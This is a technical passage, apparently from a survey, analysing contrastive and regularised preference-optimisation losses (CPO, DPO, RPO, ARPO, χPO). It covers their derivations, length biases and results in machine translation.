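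On any pair of responses, DPO's loss and CPO's preference term differ by at most β times the size of the reference model's log-probability gap. Dropping the reference shifts the input of the log-sigmoid by that amount, and the slope of −log σ never exceeds 1 in size. If the reference gives the two responses log-probabilities of −30 and −32, and β is 0.1, the difference is at most 0.2. In the data that Yang and colleagues examined, the gaps had a standard deviation of 47, and a gap of that size allows a difference of 4.7 at the same β. The DPO loss on a pair starts at 0.69, so CPO's preference term can be a good approximation in the first case but can't be relied on in the second.

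The preference term can also be justified without treating it as an approximation. With a uniform reference, the KL penalty in the RLHF objective becomes a bonus for spreading probability widely, and the optimal policy gives each response a probability proportional to exp(r(x, y) / β). DPO's derivation holds unchanged, provided that responses have a maximum length, since otherwise no uniform distribution over them exists. CPO's preference term is then exactly the DPO loss for this modified objective. But the objective is a strange one, because its optimal policy gives two equally good responses equal probability even if one has ten tokens and the other 300, and nothing except the reward keeps the policy away from gibberish.

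### From the KL constraint to the supervised term

Xu and colleagues want the policy to stay close to the chosen responses, so they minimise the preference term subject to a constraint:

E[ KL( π_w ‖ π_θ ) ] < ε

The CPO derivation moves the constraint into the loss with a Lagrange multiplier λ, which gives the preference term plus λ · E[ KL( π_w ‖ π_θ ) ]. It then reuses the assumption of Theorem 1 that π_w gives the chosen response probability 1. Under that assumption, the KL divergence reduces to 1 · log 1 − 1 · log π_θ(y_w | x), which equals the supervised term, −log π_θ(y_w | x).

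The assumption does no harm here, because the supervised term follows without it, even when a prompt has many good answers. For any π_w, the KL divergence equals a term that involves only π_w, and so doesn't affect training, minus the average of log π_θ(y | x) over responses drawn from π_w. If the chosen responses are samples from π_w, their average log-likelihood under π_θ estimates that second term.

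In constrained optimisation, the weight λ depends on the limit ε. A tight limit needs a large λ, while a limit that the policy would respect anyway needs λ = 0. Xu and colleagues set λ to 1, which amounts to choosing an ε without knowing its value, and the derivation gives no reason to prefer 1 to 0.1 or 10.

This KL divergence also runs in the opposite direction from the one in RLHF. RLHF's divergence is averaged over the policy's own responses, so it penalises the policy for generating responses that are very unlikely under the reference model. CPO's is averaged over the chosen responses, so it penalises the policy only for giving those responses low probability. For example, if there is one chosen response and the policy gives it a probability of one half, the penalty is log 2, or 0.69, whether the other half goes to good translations or to nonsense.

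The supervised term therefore protects the chosen response but does not replace the missing reference model. In the three-response example from Liu and colleagues, a and b have the same reference probability, so CPO's preference term equals the DPO loss, and the supervised term rules out the same bad policy.

### What does losing the reference do?

The margin in CPO's preference term is DPO's margin plus a fixed offset for each pair, c = β log π_ref(y_w | x) − β log π_ref(y_l | x), where π_ref is the starting checkpoint. DPO therefore starts every pair at a margin of 0, whereas CPO starts each pair at c, the starting model's log-probability gap between the two responses, scaled by β. As in R-DPO, the offset changes how much a pair counts but not the direction in which the preference term pushes the model.

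Part of the offset comes from length. Suppose the chosen response has 60 tokens, the rejected one has 40, and the starting model gives every token a log-probability of −0.5. The responses then have log-probabilities of −30 and −20. With β at 0.1, DPO starts at a margin of 0 and a weight of 0.05. CPO starts at u = 0.1 × (−10) = −1 and a weight of 0.1 × σ(1) = 0.073. The table also shows the same pair with the labels swapped, and two pairs with lengths more typical of chat.

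| Chosen tokens | Rejected tokens | DPO margin at start | DPO weight | CPO gap u at start | CPO weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | 0 | 0.05 | −1 | 0.073 |
| 40 | 60 | 0 | 0.05 | 1 | 0.027 |
| 300 | 200 | 0 | 0.05 | −5 | 0.099 |
| 200 | 300 | 0 | 0.05 | 5 | 0.0007 |

In the chat-length pairs, CPO gives about 150 times as much weight to the pair with the longer chosen response as to the other pair. It also keeps the weight on that pair high for longer than DPO does. DPO reaches a margin of 2, where the weight has dropped to 0.012, once the log-probability gap has moved by 20 in favour of the chosen response. CPO needs a move of 70 to reach the same margin, because the chosen response's log-probability starts 50 below the rejected one's due to its extra length.

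In this example the offset is −0.05 for every extra token in the chosen response. R-DPO's offset is +α for every extra token, so CPO's preference term behaves like R-DPO with the sign reversed. On data where judges tended to prefer longer answers, CPO would probably push the model towards longer answers more strongly than DPO does, unless the supervised term counteracts this. SimPO, another loss without a reference model, uses the average log-probability per token instead of the sum, which removes most of this dependence on length.

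The uniform reference is part of the cause, so omitting the reference model is not a neutral choice. The uniform reference gives every response the same probability, whereas a language model that picked every token at random would give long responses much less probability than short ones. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and β at 0.1, using that random model as the reference would add an offset of about +1 for each extra token in the chosen response. This would far outweigh the −0.05, and CPO would then strongly favour pairs with a shorter chosen response.

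Apart from length, the offset depends on how probable each response was under the model at the start. One of the three candidate translations came from ALMA, the model being trained, and a model usually gives its own output a high probability. If ALMA's translation is the rejected one and GPT-4's is the chosen one, u probably starts below 0 and the pair gets extra weight. If ALMA's translation is the chosen one, the pair gets less weight. This seems sensible, since the model has more to change in the first case.

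One clear advantage of dropping the reference model is that CPO's margin u, unlike DPO's, is positive exactly when the policy gives the chosen response more probability than the rejected one. That is a good goal for two translations of similar length, but a poor one for answers of 200 and 300 tokens, because the shorter answer will normally be more probable even when it is worse.

Xu and colleagues trained mostly on single sentences, which favours the approximation. They report that the preference term alone and plain DPO gave average scores within 0.04 points of each other on all three quality measures, both into and out of English. This is only weak evidence that the approximation holds for translation, because both runs left ALMA slightly worse than before, and two losses that barely change a model are bound to give similar results. Hugging Face nevertheless describes CPO as "a general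 approximation of the DPO loss" that also suits chat, where the lengths of the two responses can differ by hundreds of tokens.

### Is the supervised term a sum or an average?

The formula of Xu and colleagues sums the supervised term over tokens. Software often averages it instead, and the choice decides what kind of method CPO is. For the pair with 60 chosen and 40 rejected tokens, the coefficients at the start of training are:

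| Supervised term | Push up on the chosen response | Push down on the rejected response | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum over tokens | 1.073 | 0.073 | 15 to 1 |
| Average over tokens | 0.090 | 0.073 | 1.2 to 1 |

If the SFT loss is summed over tokens and β is 0.1, the push down on the rejected response is at most one eleventh of the push up on the chosen one, so CPO is SFT with a mild correction. If the loss is averaged over tokens, CPO starts out close to DPO without a reference model. But for the pair with 200 chosen and 300 rejected tokens, even the averaged version is mostly SFT, with a ratio of about 8 to 1, because the preference term has almost no weight.

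Hugging Face's trainer, the most convenient public implementation, uses β = 0.1 and a supervised weight of 1 by default. Its documentation implies that the preference term sums over tokens, and describes the supervised term as "the mean negative log likelihood loss" on the chosen responses. That wording most naturally means an average per token, which PyTorch's standard cross-entropy function computes by default, but it could also mean that the loss is summed within each response and then averaged over responses. The original experiments may not have used this trainer, since according to the *ALMA* repository, Xu and colleagues released their models in January 2024 and CPO became part of Hugging Face's library that March.

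## What did CPO achieve in machine translation?

CPO is known mainly for ALMA-13B-R, a translation model that Xu and colleagues made by applying CPO to ALMA. In early 2024, it matched GPT-4 on automatic metrics. It is less clear whether human readers would have rated the two equally, because Xu and colleagues had used the same metrics to choose the model's training data.

### The experiment

The training data cover German, Czech, Icelandic, Chinese and Russian, translated into and out of English. FLORES-200 supplied about 2,000 sentences for each of the ten directions. Scores from KIWI-XXL and XCOMET determined which of the GPT-4, ALMA and human translations was best and which was worst.

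About 2,000 further examples were labelled with human preferences between GPT-4 and Google Translate, which brought the total to 22,000. Without the human labels, the average KIWI-XXL score for translation from English was 85.75 instead of 85.74, so the results come almost entirely from data that the metrics labelled.

Xu and colleagues trained the 12 million adapter weights for one pass over the data, with β set to 0.1. They tested on sentences from WMT, an annual machine translation conference with a competition. The table gives average KIWI-XXL scores across the five languages.

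| Model | Out of English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| ALMA-13B before preference training | 82.66 | 81.50 |
| SFT on the chosen translations | 82.42 | 81.99 |
| DPO | 82.07 | 81.36 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 84.74 | 82.42 |
| CPO (ALMA-13B-R) | 85.74 | 82.43 |
| GPT-4 | 83.83 | 82.60 |
| WMT competition winners | 84.81 | 81.19 |

For translation into English, SFT alone gives about half of CPO's gain (0.49 of 0.93 points), and 70% of it on XCOMET. For translation out of English, SFT slightly lowers the score, while CPO raises it by 3.08 points. Xu and colleagues use an estimate that a 1.24-point difference between two systems on KIWI-XXL agrees with human rankings 80% of the time. By that standard, CPO's gain is large out of English and modest into English.

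The comparison with GPT-4, which used a preview version from November 2023, is now out of date. ALMA-13B-R trailed GPT-4o when Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025) compared them in *M²PO*. From English into German, ALMA-13B-R scored 84.0 on XCOMET and GPT-4o scored 88.2.

### Which part of the loss does the work?

Adding a supervised term to DPO gives most of CPO's improvement. In translation out of English, SFT alone lowers the score by 0.24 and DPO alone lowers it by 0.59, but the two losses together raise it by 2.08, two-thirds of CPO's gain. Into English, the combination gives practically all of the gain. CPO's improvement therefore comes mainly from combining the two losses, rather than from dropping the reference model, which Xu and colleagues tried to justify with a theorem.

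When translating from English, CPO still scores one point higher than DPO combined with the supervised term. This might be due to the offsets that come from dropping the reference model, or to chance, since Xu and colleagues don't report the spread over repeated runs. CPO's 3.3-point lead over SFT also suggests that their code averaged the supervised term over tokens. If the code had summed the term, CPO would be SFT with a mild correction, and such a large lead would be surprising.

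Agrawal, de Souza and colleagues (2024), in *Modeling User Preferences with Automatic Metrics*, ran a similar comparison on another translation model, TowerInstruct-7B, using their own 18,000 preference pairs. They scored the translations with COMET, a metric from the same family as KIWI-XXL that also uses a human reference. For translation out of English, the model scored 84.32 before further training, 84.26 with SFT, 84.64 with DPO, 84.99 with DPO plus a supervised term, and 85.05 with CPO. Dropping the reference model, as CPO does, made no real difference here. Plain DPO lowered the log-probabilities of both the chosen and the rejected translations during training, so likelihood displacement is a plausible reason for its weak results.

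The rejected translations have to be good. When Xu and colleagues replaced them with copies of the chosen translations, damaged by randomly deleting words and swapping adjacent ones, the score for translation out of English dropped from 85.74 to 83.13, which wiped out most of the gain over the original ALMA. The shape of the loss probably explains this. If a damaged translation starts with a log-probability 40 below that of the chosen one, the gap u is already 4 and the preference term's weight is 0.002, compared with 0.05 for two equally likely translations. The model therefore learns almost nothing from such a pair beyond what it would learn from SFT.

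### Did the translations improve, or only the scores?

Xu and colleagues used KIWI-XXL and XCOMET both to choose the training data and to score the trained model's translations. A model trained this way might learn to produce translations that score highly even where the metrics are wrong. They offered several replies to this concern.

The researchers first rebuilt the data using only one of the two metrics to choose the pairs. With XCOMET alone, the KIWI-XXL score for translation out of English still rose from 82.66 to 85.43. They also scored the models with BLEURT, a metric from a different family, and those scores rose from 75.02 to 76.04 out of English and from 73.96 to 74.79 into English.

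These checks are weaker than they look because metrics trained on similar data make similar errors, so a rise in BLEURT is not independent evidence. In *Adding Chocolate to Mint*, Pombal, Guerreiro and colleagues (2025) had a model write 20 translations of each sentence and kept the one that a given metric scored highest. This inflated the scores of related metrics as well. COMET and BLEURT, whose scores for individual translations had a correlation of 0.75, distorted results in similar ways. They did not test preference training, and they expect less distortion when a metric influences the output through training data than when it picks the final output.

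Xu and colleagues also argue that the metrics must be hard to game, since DPO and SFT on the same data failed to raise the scores for translation out of English. This doesn't follow, because those failures are little evidence of how CPO raised the scores, and the method that optimises a metric most effectively has the most opportunity to exploit the metric's errors.

Human raters are a better check. Four bilingual speakers each scored ALMA's and ALMA-13B-R's English translations of 100 Chinese sentences from 0 to 6, without knowing which model wrote which. ALMA averaged 4.86 and ALMA-13B-R averaged 5.16. ALMA-13B-R won on 37.5% of the 400 sentences, lost on 22.2% and tied on the rest, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance.

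So the translations from Chinese did improve. But the raters did not see translations by the SFT model, which achieves 59% of CPO's gain on KIWI-XXL in this direction. They also did not judge translations out of English, where CPO's advantage is largest and most disputed.

The dispute is about BLEU, an older metric that counts short word sequences shared with a human reference translation. In translation from English, CPO lowered BLEU from 31.87 to 27.03, while SFT and DPO each lowered it by only about one point. The thresholds that Xu and colleagues use imply that a BLEU drop of this size should match human judgement at least 85% of the time, and that the KIWI-XXL gain should do so more than 90% of the time. BLEU fell while KIWI-XXL rose, so at least one of these estimates does not apply here.

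Under the heading "Stop Using BLEU", Xu and colleagues argue that BLEU is unreliable because human references are often flawed and a good translation can use different words from the reference. They cite the WMT winner for Czech-to-English translation, which has a BLEU score of 64, far higher than most other systems, but ranks below GPT-4 on the reference-free metrics. They suspect that its training data resembled the test set.

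This shows that BLEU can overrate a system, but it doesn't explain why CPO's score fell. GPT-4 was not trained to imitate these references either, yet its BLEU score for translation from English was 33.23, higher than ALMA's. A model can evidently score well on the reference-free metrics without departing as far from human wording as CPO did.

### Where the drop in BLEU comes from

In *Is Preference Alignment Always the Best Option to Enhance LLM-Based Translation?*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Rei and colleagues (2024) repeated the ALMA experiment with the original code and varied the candidate translations. They measured overlap with the reference using chrF, which compares sequences of characters instead of words. For the runs below, they used XCOMET to choose the preference pairs, and the scores are for translation out of English.

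| Training | Source of the candidates | KIWI-XXL | chrF |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 81.17 | 49.49 |
| SFT | ALMA, GPT-4 and human | 81.67 | 50.28 |
| CPO | ALMA, GPT-4 and human | 83.60 | 47.69 |
| CPO | ALMA and GPT-4 | 81.97 | 50.67 |
| CPO | ALMA only | 82.91 | 49.02 |
| CPO | ALMA only, with tuned quality gaps | 83.47 | 49.11 |

Removing the human translations reverses the drop in chrF but eliminates two-thirds of the KIWI-XXL gain. For the last row, Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues sampled 50 translations per sentence from ALMA itself and paired one slightly better than its usual output with one moderately worse. This kept nearly all of the KIWI-XXL gain and most of the overlap with human wording, so better scores did not require the large drop in chrF.

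CPO was also much more sensitive than SFT to where the chosen translations came from. When Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues always used the human translation as the chosen one, CPO's chrF fell to 39.81 and its KIWI-XXL score to 80.01, both below the untrained model's scores. SFT on the same chosen translations raised both scores. CPO probably did worse because translations by different authors differ in style as well as quality, so the preference term can widen the likelihood gap between them by exaggerating one author's style. This is harder when both translations come from the same model.

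Length is one such difference. When Agrawal and colleagues trained TowerInstruct-7B with CPO on the ALMA-R data, its outputs became significantly longer and chrF for translation out of English fell from 52.25 to 49.87. The chosen translations in that data are longer on average than the rejected ones, and many come from GPT-4. With their own data, drawn from six systems, CPO raised chrF to 52.95. CPO's preference term gives extra weight to pairs with a longer chosen response, which may have added to the effect seen with ALMA-R. But they did not train DPO on the ALMA-R data, so their experiment can't separate the effect of the loss from that of the data.

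Agrawal and colleagues also had professional linguists rate five systems on a scale from 0 to 100. From English into German, ALMA-13B-R scored 84.96 and GPT-4 scored 87.98, which is not a significant difference. From Chinese into English, ALMA-13B-R came last with 66.02, compared with 79.12 for GPT-4. Their KIWI-XXL scores in this direction had been within half a point of each other on the previous year's test set. Only one linguist rated each language pair, and up to a quarter of the Chinese source sentences were faulty, but these problems are unlikely to explain a 13-point gap. The claim that ALMA-13B-R matched GPT-4 holds for the metrics but has little support from human ratings.

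The preference labels are noisy. Xu and colleagues built their data using the average of KIWI-XXL and XCOMET scores, but the translation with the highest average was ranked best by the linguist in only about 46% of cases. In *Cross-Preference Learning for Sentence-Level and Context-Aware Machine Translation* (2026), blind annotators checked 200 metric-labelled pairs for translation into Spanish. They preferred the chosen translation in 112 cases and the rejected one in 66.

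Some of the errors are systematic. Wang, Xu and colleagues found that KIWI-XXL and XCOMET often give high scores to fluent translations that leave out or invent content. CPO was meant to train models to avoid omissions, but metrics that overlook omissions cannot reliably label the translations containing them as rejected.

### X-ALMA and over-rejection

Nine months after CPO, two of its developers took a different view of the drop in BLEU. In *X-ALMA*, Xu, Murray and colleagues (2024) extended ALMA to 50 languages and attributed the drop to "over-rejection". The two translations in a pair often differ by only a few words, so training against the rejected one also penalises most of the wording of the chosen one. The model moves to another style, usually keeping the meaning intact but introducing some errors.

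Their remedy, Adaptive Rejection Preference Optimization (ARPO), keeps CPO's supervised term and multiplies the rejected log-probability by a factor τ between 0 and 1:

L_ARPO = −E[ log σ( β log π_θ(y_w | x) − τ β log π_θ(y_l | x) ) + log π_θ(y_w | x) ]

τ = min( e^(ηz) − 1, 1 )

Here z is the absolute difference between the two translations' average log-probabilities per token, and η is 1.5. This resembles the down-weighting that Hejna and colleagues used for robots, except that τ varies from pair to pair.

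For two 60-token translations with log-probabilities of −30 (chosen) and −32 (rejected), z is 0.033 and τ is 0.05. If τ is treated as a constant, the preference term pushes the chosen translation up with a coefficient of 0.094 and the rejected one down with a coefficient of 0.005, while CPO uses 0.045 for both. ARPO is therefore close to plain SFT here. Once z reaches 0.46, τ is 1 and the loss is the same as CPO's.

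One weakness is that z is based on the two translations' likelihood under the model, which is only a rough guide to their similarity. Two quite different sentences can have the same average log-probability, and ARPO would then hardly use the rejected one.

Xu, Murray and colleagues compared the losses on six languages from different families, including Finnish, Georgian and Korean. The scores are averages for translation out of English. COMET-22 is a version of COMET.

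| Training after SFT | BLEU | COMET-22 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.5 | 90.1 |
| DPO | 0.7 | 53.6 |
| DPO with a supervised term | 23.5 | 90.2 |
| SimPO | 0.0 | 16.7 |
| SimPO with a supervised term | 23.3 | 89.7 |
| CPO | 22.2 | 90.2 |
| ARPO | 27.8 | 90.6 |

This is the most striking evidence for the supervised term in translation. DPO and SimPO severely degraded the model without the term, and adding it only brought COMET-22 back to roughly its earlier score. CPO scored 0.1 higher than the SFT model on COMET-22 but four points lower on BLEU. Only ARPO improved on both metrics.

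The data may have been unusually ill-suited to CPO. Xu, Murray and colleagues always used the human reference or GPT-4o's revision of the model's output as the chosen translation, and the model's own output as the rejected one. This avoided the bias of ranking translations by metric, but it brought back the problem of pairs whose translations come from different sources. Gisserot-Boukhlef and colleagues had seen CPO fail in a similar setting, where the human reference was always the chosen translation.

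Dragomir, Brad and Ionescu (2026), in *CLewR*, trained newer models on part of the X-ALMA data, for six Romance languages. ARPO usually beat CPO. On Gemma2-9B, BLEU for translation out of English was 33.5 with CPO, 35.4 with ARPO and 23.3 with DPOP, a variant of DPO that penalises a drop in the probability of the chosen response. On Llama-3.1-8B, CPO scored below 2 in repeated runs, while ARPO reached 33.5 and DPOP 31.5. Dragomir and colleagues also added to τ a direct measure of how similar the two translations are. This mostly improved ARPO, which suggests that z is indeed too crude.

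CPO's gains depend largely on the starting model. On GemmaX2-9B, which its developers had already tuned for translation, CPO, ARPO and DPOP each raised COMET-22 scores for translation from English by 0.1 to 0.3 points.

### Later uses

Researchers still use the CPO loss in translation, often with better data. Wang, Xu and colleagues multiply each KIWI-XXL score by a factor for faithfulness to the source, so that fluent translations that omit content rank lower. They apply CPO to four pairs per sentence instead of one. On GemmaX2, XCOMET rose from 87.2 to 87.8 with SFT, 88.6 with ordinary CPO and 89.7 with their method. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, SFT alone gave about three-quarters of CPO's gain. The SFT and CPO runs used different candidate rankings, so these comparisons don't isolate the effect of the loss.

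*Qwen-MT-Lumen at WMT2026* (2026) applies this method online. The model writes eight new translations at each step, and a judge scores them to form four pairs. CPO's main conveniences were its fixed dataset and its saving in memory. This system has neither, because it trains on new translations and its loss again includes a frozen reference model. *Better Literary Translation* (2026) tests CPO and SimPO as variants of DPO alongside GRPO, a reinforcement-learning method. Its GRPO reward combines a learned reward model with BLEU, which adds a stable signal.

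CPO has also been used outside translation. Search systems that rank documents need example queries to learn from, and earlier pipelines had a language model write 100,000 queries, then discarded 90% of them. Krastev and colleagues applied the three-candidate method to this problem. They took one query from a human, one from a 70-billion-parameter model and one from the 8-billion-parameter model they wanted to train, and used a relevance score to pick the best and worst. They report that CPO training reduced the need for filtering and improved retrieval. *Teacher Demonstrations in a BabyLM's Zone of Proximal Development* (2025) uses CPO in dialogue to train a small model to prefer a larger model's replies to its own.

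## Is there a theoretical reason to add a supervised term to DPO?

Liu and colleagues derived RPO's supervised term from pessimism, the principle of judging each policy by the worst reward that still fits the data. The derivation works for an idealised class of reward functions, and part of it fails for others. It also gives little guidance on how large the term should be.

### Rewards that the data leave open

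A reward learned from a limited number of comparisons is more reliable for some responses than for others. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) illustrates this with two responses, the first of which has a slightly higher but much less certain estimated reward. RLHF and DPO favour the first because they treat the estimates as exact. If the estimates are 0.72 ± 0.30 and 0.70 ± 0.05, the lowest plausible rewards are 0.42 and 0.65, so a cautious learner would pick the second response.

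Training makes such errors matter more, because a policy optimized for high estimated rewards will move towards responses whose rewards are overestimated, often ones that the data barely cover. This is called overoptimization. The KL penalty limits how far the policy moves from the reference model, but Liu and colleagues argue that the penalty isn't enough to prevent it.

### From the worst-case reward to the RPO loss

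Let L(r) be the average Bradley-Terry loss of a reward function r on the preference pairs. Liu and colleagues choose the policy that solves

max over π, min over r: η · E[ r(x, y) − r(x, y′) − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref ) ] + L(r)

Here y is drawn from the policy π, and y′ from a fixed baseline distribution π_base. For each policy, an imaginary adversary picks the reward function that makes the policy look worst relative to the baseline, while L(r) penalizes any misfit to the data. When η is small, the adversary has to fit the data closely. The baseline is needed because comparisons depend only on differences in reward. Without it, the adversary could lower every reward by the same amount without increasing L(r).

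This problem is hard to solve for a language model because each candidate policy requires a new worst-case reward. Four steps turn the problem into an ordinary loss.

1. **Swap the order.** Under conditions on the reward functions, the maximin problem has the same solution as the minimax problem, in which the reward function is chosen first and the policy responds to it.

2. **Solve for the policy.** The best policy for a given reward is the RLHF-optimal policy π_r from DPO's derivation, and its KL-penalised reward is β log Z(x). What remains is a problem in r alone:

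   min over r: η · E[ β log Z(x) − r(x, y′) ] + L(r)

3. **Replace the reward with the policy.** DPO's identity r = β log(π_r / π_ref) + β log Z(x) makes the log Z terms cancel. The bracket becomes −β log( π_r(y′ | x) / π_ref(y′ | x) ), and L(r) becomes the DPO loss.

4. **Drop the constant.** The reference probability doesn't change during training, which leaves

   L_RPO = L_DPO − ηβ · E[ log π_θ(y′ | x) ]

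This is DPO plus a supervised term on the baseline responses, with weight λ = ηβ.

Liu and colleagues point out that the supervised term changes the direction of a pair's gradient, while β only rescales it. But β also affects how quickly a pair's weight shrinks during training, and therefore which pairs contribute most to the total gradient.

The change of direction can be very small. The RPO experiments use η = 0.005. If the supervised term sums over tokens, it adds 0.005β to the upward push on the chosen response, while DPO's own push starts at 0.5β. The addition is therefore 1% of DPO's push at the start, whatever β is, so RPO begins as almost plain DPO. The two pushes are equal only when the margin reaches about 5.3.

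### Why the chosen responses serve as the baseline

The baseline sets the policy's default behaviour when the comparisons don't determine the reward. Without any comparisons, the loss would be the supervised term alone, and the policy minimising it would be π_base.

Liu and colleagues require only that the data cover the baseline. They suggest either the chosen responses or the initial model's responses as the baseline, and use the chosen responses, which are in the dataset by definition. This choice simplifies the coverage condition, because it is then enough for the chosen responses to cover the policy that one hopes to match. It also adds almost no computation, since DPO already computes log π_θ(y_w | x), whereas a baseline of reference-model responses would require new samples.

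The theorem doesn't favour chosen responses over rejected ones. The dataset covers both, so a baseline of rejected responses could satisfy the same condition, and the guarantee would have the same form. The better reason to imitate the chosen responses is that they are better answers to fall back on.

### What the theorem guarantees

Let J(π) be the average true reward of a policy, without a KL penalty. The theorem compares the learned policy π̂ with any competing policy π. The last step of its proof, before the parameters are set, gives a bound that holds with high probability:

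J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ C²η(1 + e^R)⁴ / 8 + 3H / (ηN) + β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

N is the number of preference pairs, and the rewards lie between 0 and R. H measures the complexity of the reward class and is roughly the logarithm of the number of meaningfully different reward functions in it. If η and β both shrink as 1/√N, the whole bound does too, so four times as much data halves it.

The coverage coefficient C measures how much larger the error in reward differences can be between the competing policy and the baseline than it typically is on the training pairs. If each training pair consisted of one response from the competing policy and one from the baseline, C would be at most 1. C can be very large if the competing policy mostly produces responses unlike any in the data.

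The guarantee needs only partial coverage, meaning the data must cover the policy one wants to match but need not cover every bad alternative. Because the true reward is among the adversary's options, the worst-case score can't make a policy look much better than it is. A bad response therefore doesn't score well just because it is missing from the data. A method without pessimism generally needs data covering every policy it might choose, because it could choose a bad policy whose reward it overestimates.

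Liu and colleagues extend the result to new prompts. The bound grows with the largest ratio between a prompt's frequency in the new setting and its frequency in training. To check the size of this ratio for two chatbot benchmarks, they reduced prompt embeddings from 1,536 dimensions to two and plotted them. The plots overlap, but overlap in two dimensions is weak evidence that the ratio is small.

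### How much does the bound say about real training?

The factor (1 + e^R)² makes the guarantee very weak when rewards vary widely. Even if coverage is as good as C = 1, η is optimal and we ignore the KL term, the bound falls below the full reward range only when N exceeds about 290 × H for R = 1, and about 30 million × H for R = 5. H generally grows with the number of parameters, so the bound is not useful for a model with 7 billion parameters trained on 60,000 pairs.

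This factor comes from the Bradley-Terry model. A reward difference of 5 means that the better response wins 99.3% of comparisons, and a difference of 6 means 99.8%, so it takes a great many labels to tell the two apart. Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, have the same kind of factor in their guarantee and consider it intrinsic to the preference model, so it isn't a reason to prefer another method to RPO.

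The weight is a more specific problem. The theorem sets

η = √(24H) / ( (1 + e^R)² √N ), β = 1/√N

so the weight of the supervised term, ηβ, shrinks as 1/N. In practice, Liu and colleagues chose η by test performance and used 0.005 both for a dataset with about 60,000 prompts and for one with about 7,000 examples. For the same reward class, the theorem would have given the smaller dataset a weight almost nine times as large.

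With a constant η, the first term of the bound never shrinks. For η = 0.005 and C = 1, it stays at 0.12 when R = 1 and at 3.1 when R = 2, which is more than the whole reward range. The theorem therefore no longer guarantees that the trained policy will approach the competing policy, although an upper bound can't show that the trained policy stops improving.

Some experimental evidence suggests that lasting pessimism keeps a policy short of the optimum. *LatentCP-DPO* (2026) bases its pessimism on conformal prediction, which uses held-out data to set the size of an uncertainty set. In synthetic tests with known rewards, more training data brought the policy closer to the optimum, but a gap remained because the pilot and calibration data stayed fixed. Guarding against every possible distribution, instead of a calibrated set, left a larger gap.

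### The convexity assumption

The bound applies to the original maximin problem. It applies to the RPO loss only if the swap in the first step is valid. To justify the swap, Liu and colleagues assume that the reward class is "convex-like". This condition holds if the average of any two reward functions in the class is also in the class, as with rewards that are linear in fixed features.

Neural networks don't generally meet this condition. In RPO, each setting of the model's weights defines a reward β log(π_θ / π_ref). The average of two such rewards corresponds to a policy proportional to the geometric mean of the two models' probabilities, which a network of the same size usually can't represent exactly.

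Huang and colleagues give an example where this matters. A prompt has four possible responses, with true rewards of 0.5 (safe), 1 (best), 0 (trap) and 0 (other). The reward class contains only the true reward function and a wrong one that swaps the rewards of the best response and the trap. The reference model rarely writes the best response or the trap, so with 100 pairs, about 13% of datasets contain neither. It is then impossible to tell from the comparisons which reward function is right.

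The DPO loss is the same for the two corresponding policies. By symmetry, so is the supervised term. Training may therefore return the policy for the wrong reward function. For β = 0.1, the probabilities are:

| Policy | Safe | Best | Trap | Other | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 50% | 0.5% | 0.5% | 49% | 0.26 |
| KL penalty, wrong reward | 40% | 0% | 60% | 0.3% | 0.20 |
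| KL penalty, average of the two rewards | 97% | 1% | 1% | 0.6% | 0.50 |
| KL and χ² penalties, wrong reward | 93% | 0% | 3% | 4% | 0.47 |

The third row shows the case where the class also contains the average of the two reward functions, as a convex class would. The DPO loss would still be the same for all three policies, but the supervised term would be lowest for the averaged one, which almost always gives the safe response. So the supervised term selects the cautious policy, but only if the model can represent it.

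A larger β doesn't restore the guarantee. In a version of the example with two prompts, Huang and colleagues prove that the shortfall can then shrink as slowly as 1/log N. But their example allows the model only two policies and assumes that the tie breaks the wrong way. A large language model can represent far more policies, and may come close to the averaged policy. The example disproves a general guarantee for DPO with a supervised term, but it isn't evidence that the term fails in practice.

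### Is the KL penalty itself too weak?

Huang and colleagues propose changing the penalty rather than adding a supervised term. Under a KL penalty, the optimal policy can multiply a response's reference probability by as much as e^(R/β). With R = 1 and β = 0.1, that is a factor of about 22,000, enough for one response with an overestimated reward to receive most of the policy's probability.

Their method, χPO, adds a penalty based on the χ² divergence, which is half the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over responses from the reference model. This limits the factor to roughly 1 + R/β, or 11 in the same example. The χ² divergence suits the problem because it also limits how much a reward model's error can grow from the training responses to the new policy's responses.

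The change to DPO is small. With z = π_θ(y | x) / π_ref(y | x), χPO replaces the implicit reward β log z with

β( z + log z )

and clips the resulting margin. The guarantee again shrinks as 1/√N and needs only partial coverage. It doesn't need convexity, but it does assume that the model can represent the optimal policy for the new objective and that differences in implicit reward are bounded.

In the last row of the table, χPO gives the trap only 3% of the probability despite using the wrong reward function, compared with 60% under the KL penalty. The example also shows likelihood displacement. Under the KL penalty, the safe response drops from 50% to 40%, even though it occurs in the data and usually wins its comparisons, because the model extrapolates a high reward to the unseen trap. With χPO, the safe response rises to 93%.

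χPO doesn't protect a chosen response as directly as a supervised term does. Its new link multiplies the push on each response by 1 + z. Once the chosen and rejected responses have both fallen far below their reference probabilities, z is close to 0 for each, and the gradient points in almost the same direction as DPO's. The main effect is on responses that have become more likely, since they need a much smaller rise in probability to earn the same implicit reward.

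Huang and colleagues tested χPO on summaries of Reddit posts with a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model. GPT-4o compared the outputs with the summaries in the fine-tuning dataset. The win rates are averages over three runs.

| β | Passes over the data | χPO | DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

At the usual setting of β = 0.05 and one pass through the data, χPO and DPO perform equally well. χPO is much more robust to long training and a weak penalty, though Huang and colleagues tuned two extra parameters for it. They didn't test DPO with a supervised term, so the experiment doesn't show whether that or χPO works better.

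Later theory has built on χPO. *SquareχPO* (2025) adapts it to private and corrupted preference data, and attributes DPO's need for coverage of every policy to its lack of pessimism. *Direct Preference Optimization with Rating Information* (2026) uses ratings of the responses as well as comparisons, and proves a partial-coverage guarantee for a version with a χ² penalty. (It abbreviates its method to RDPO, which has nothing to do with the length-regularised R-DPO.)

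### Replacing hard labels with a reward model

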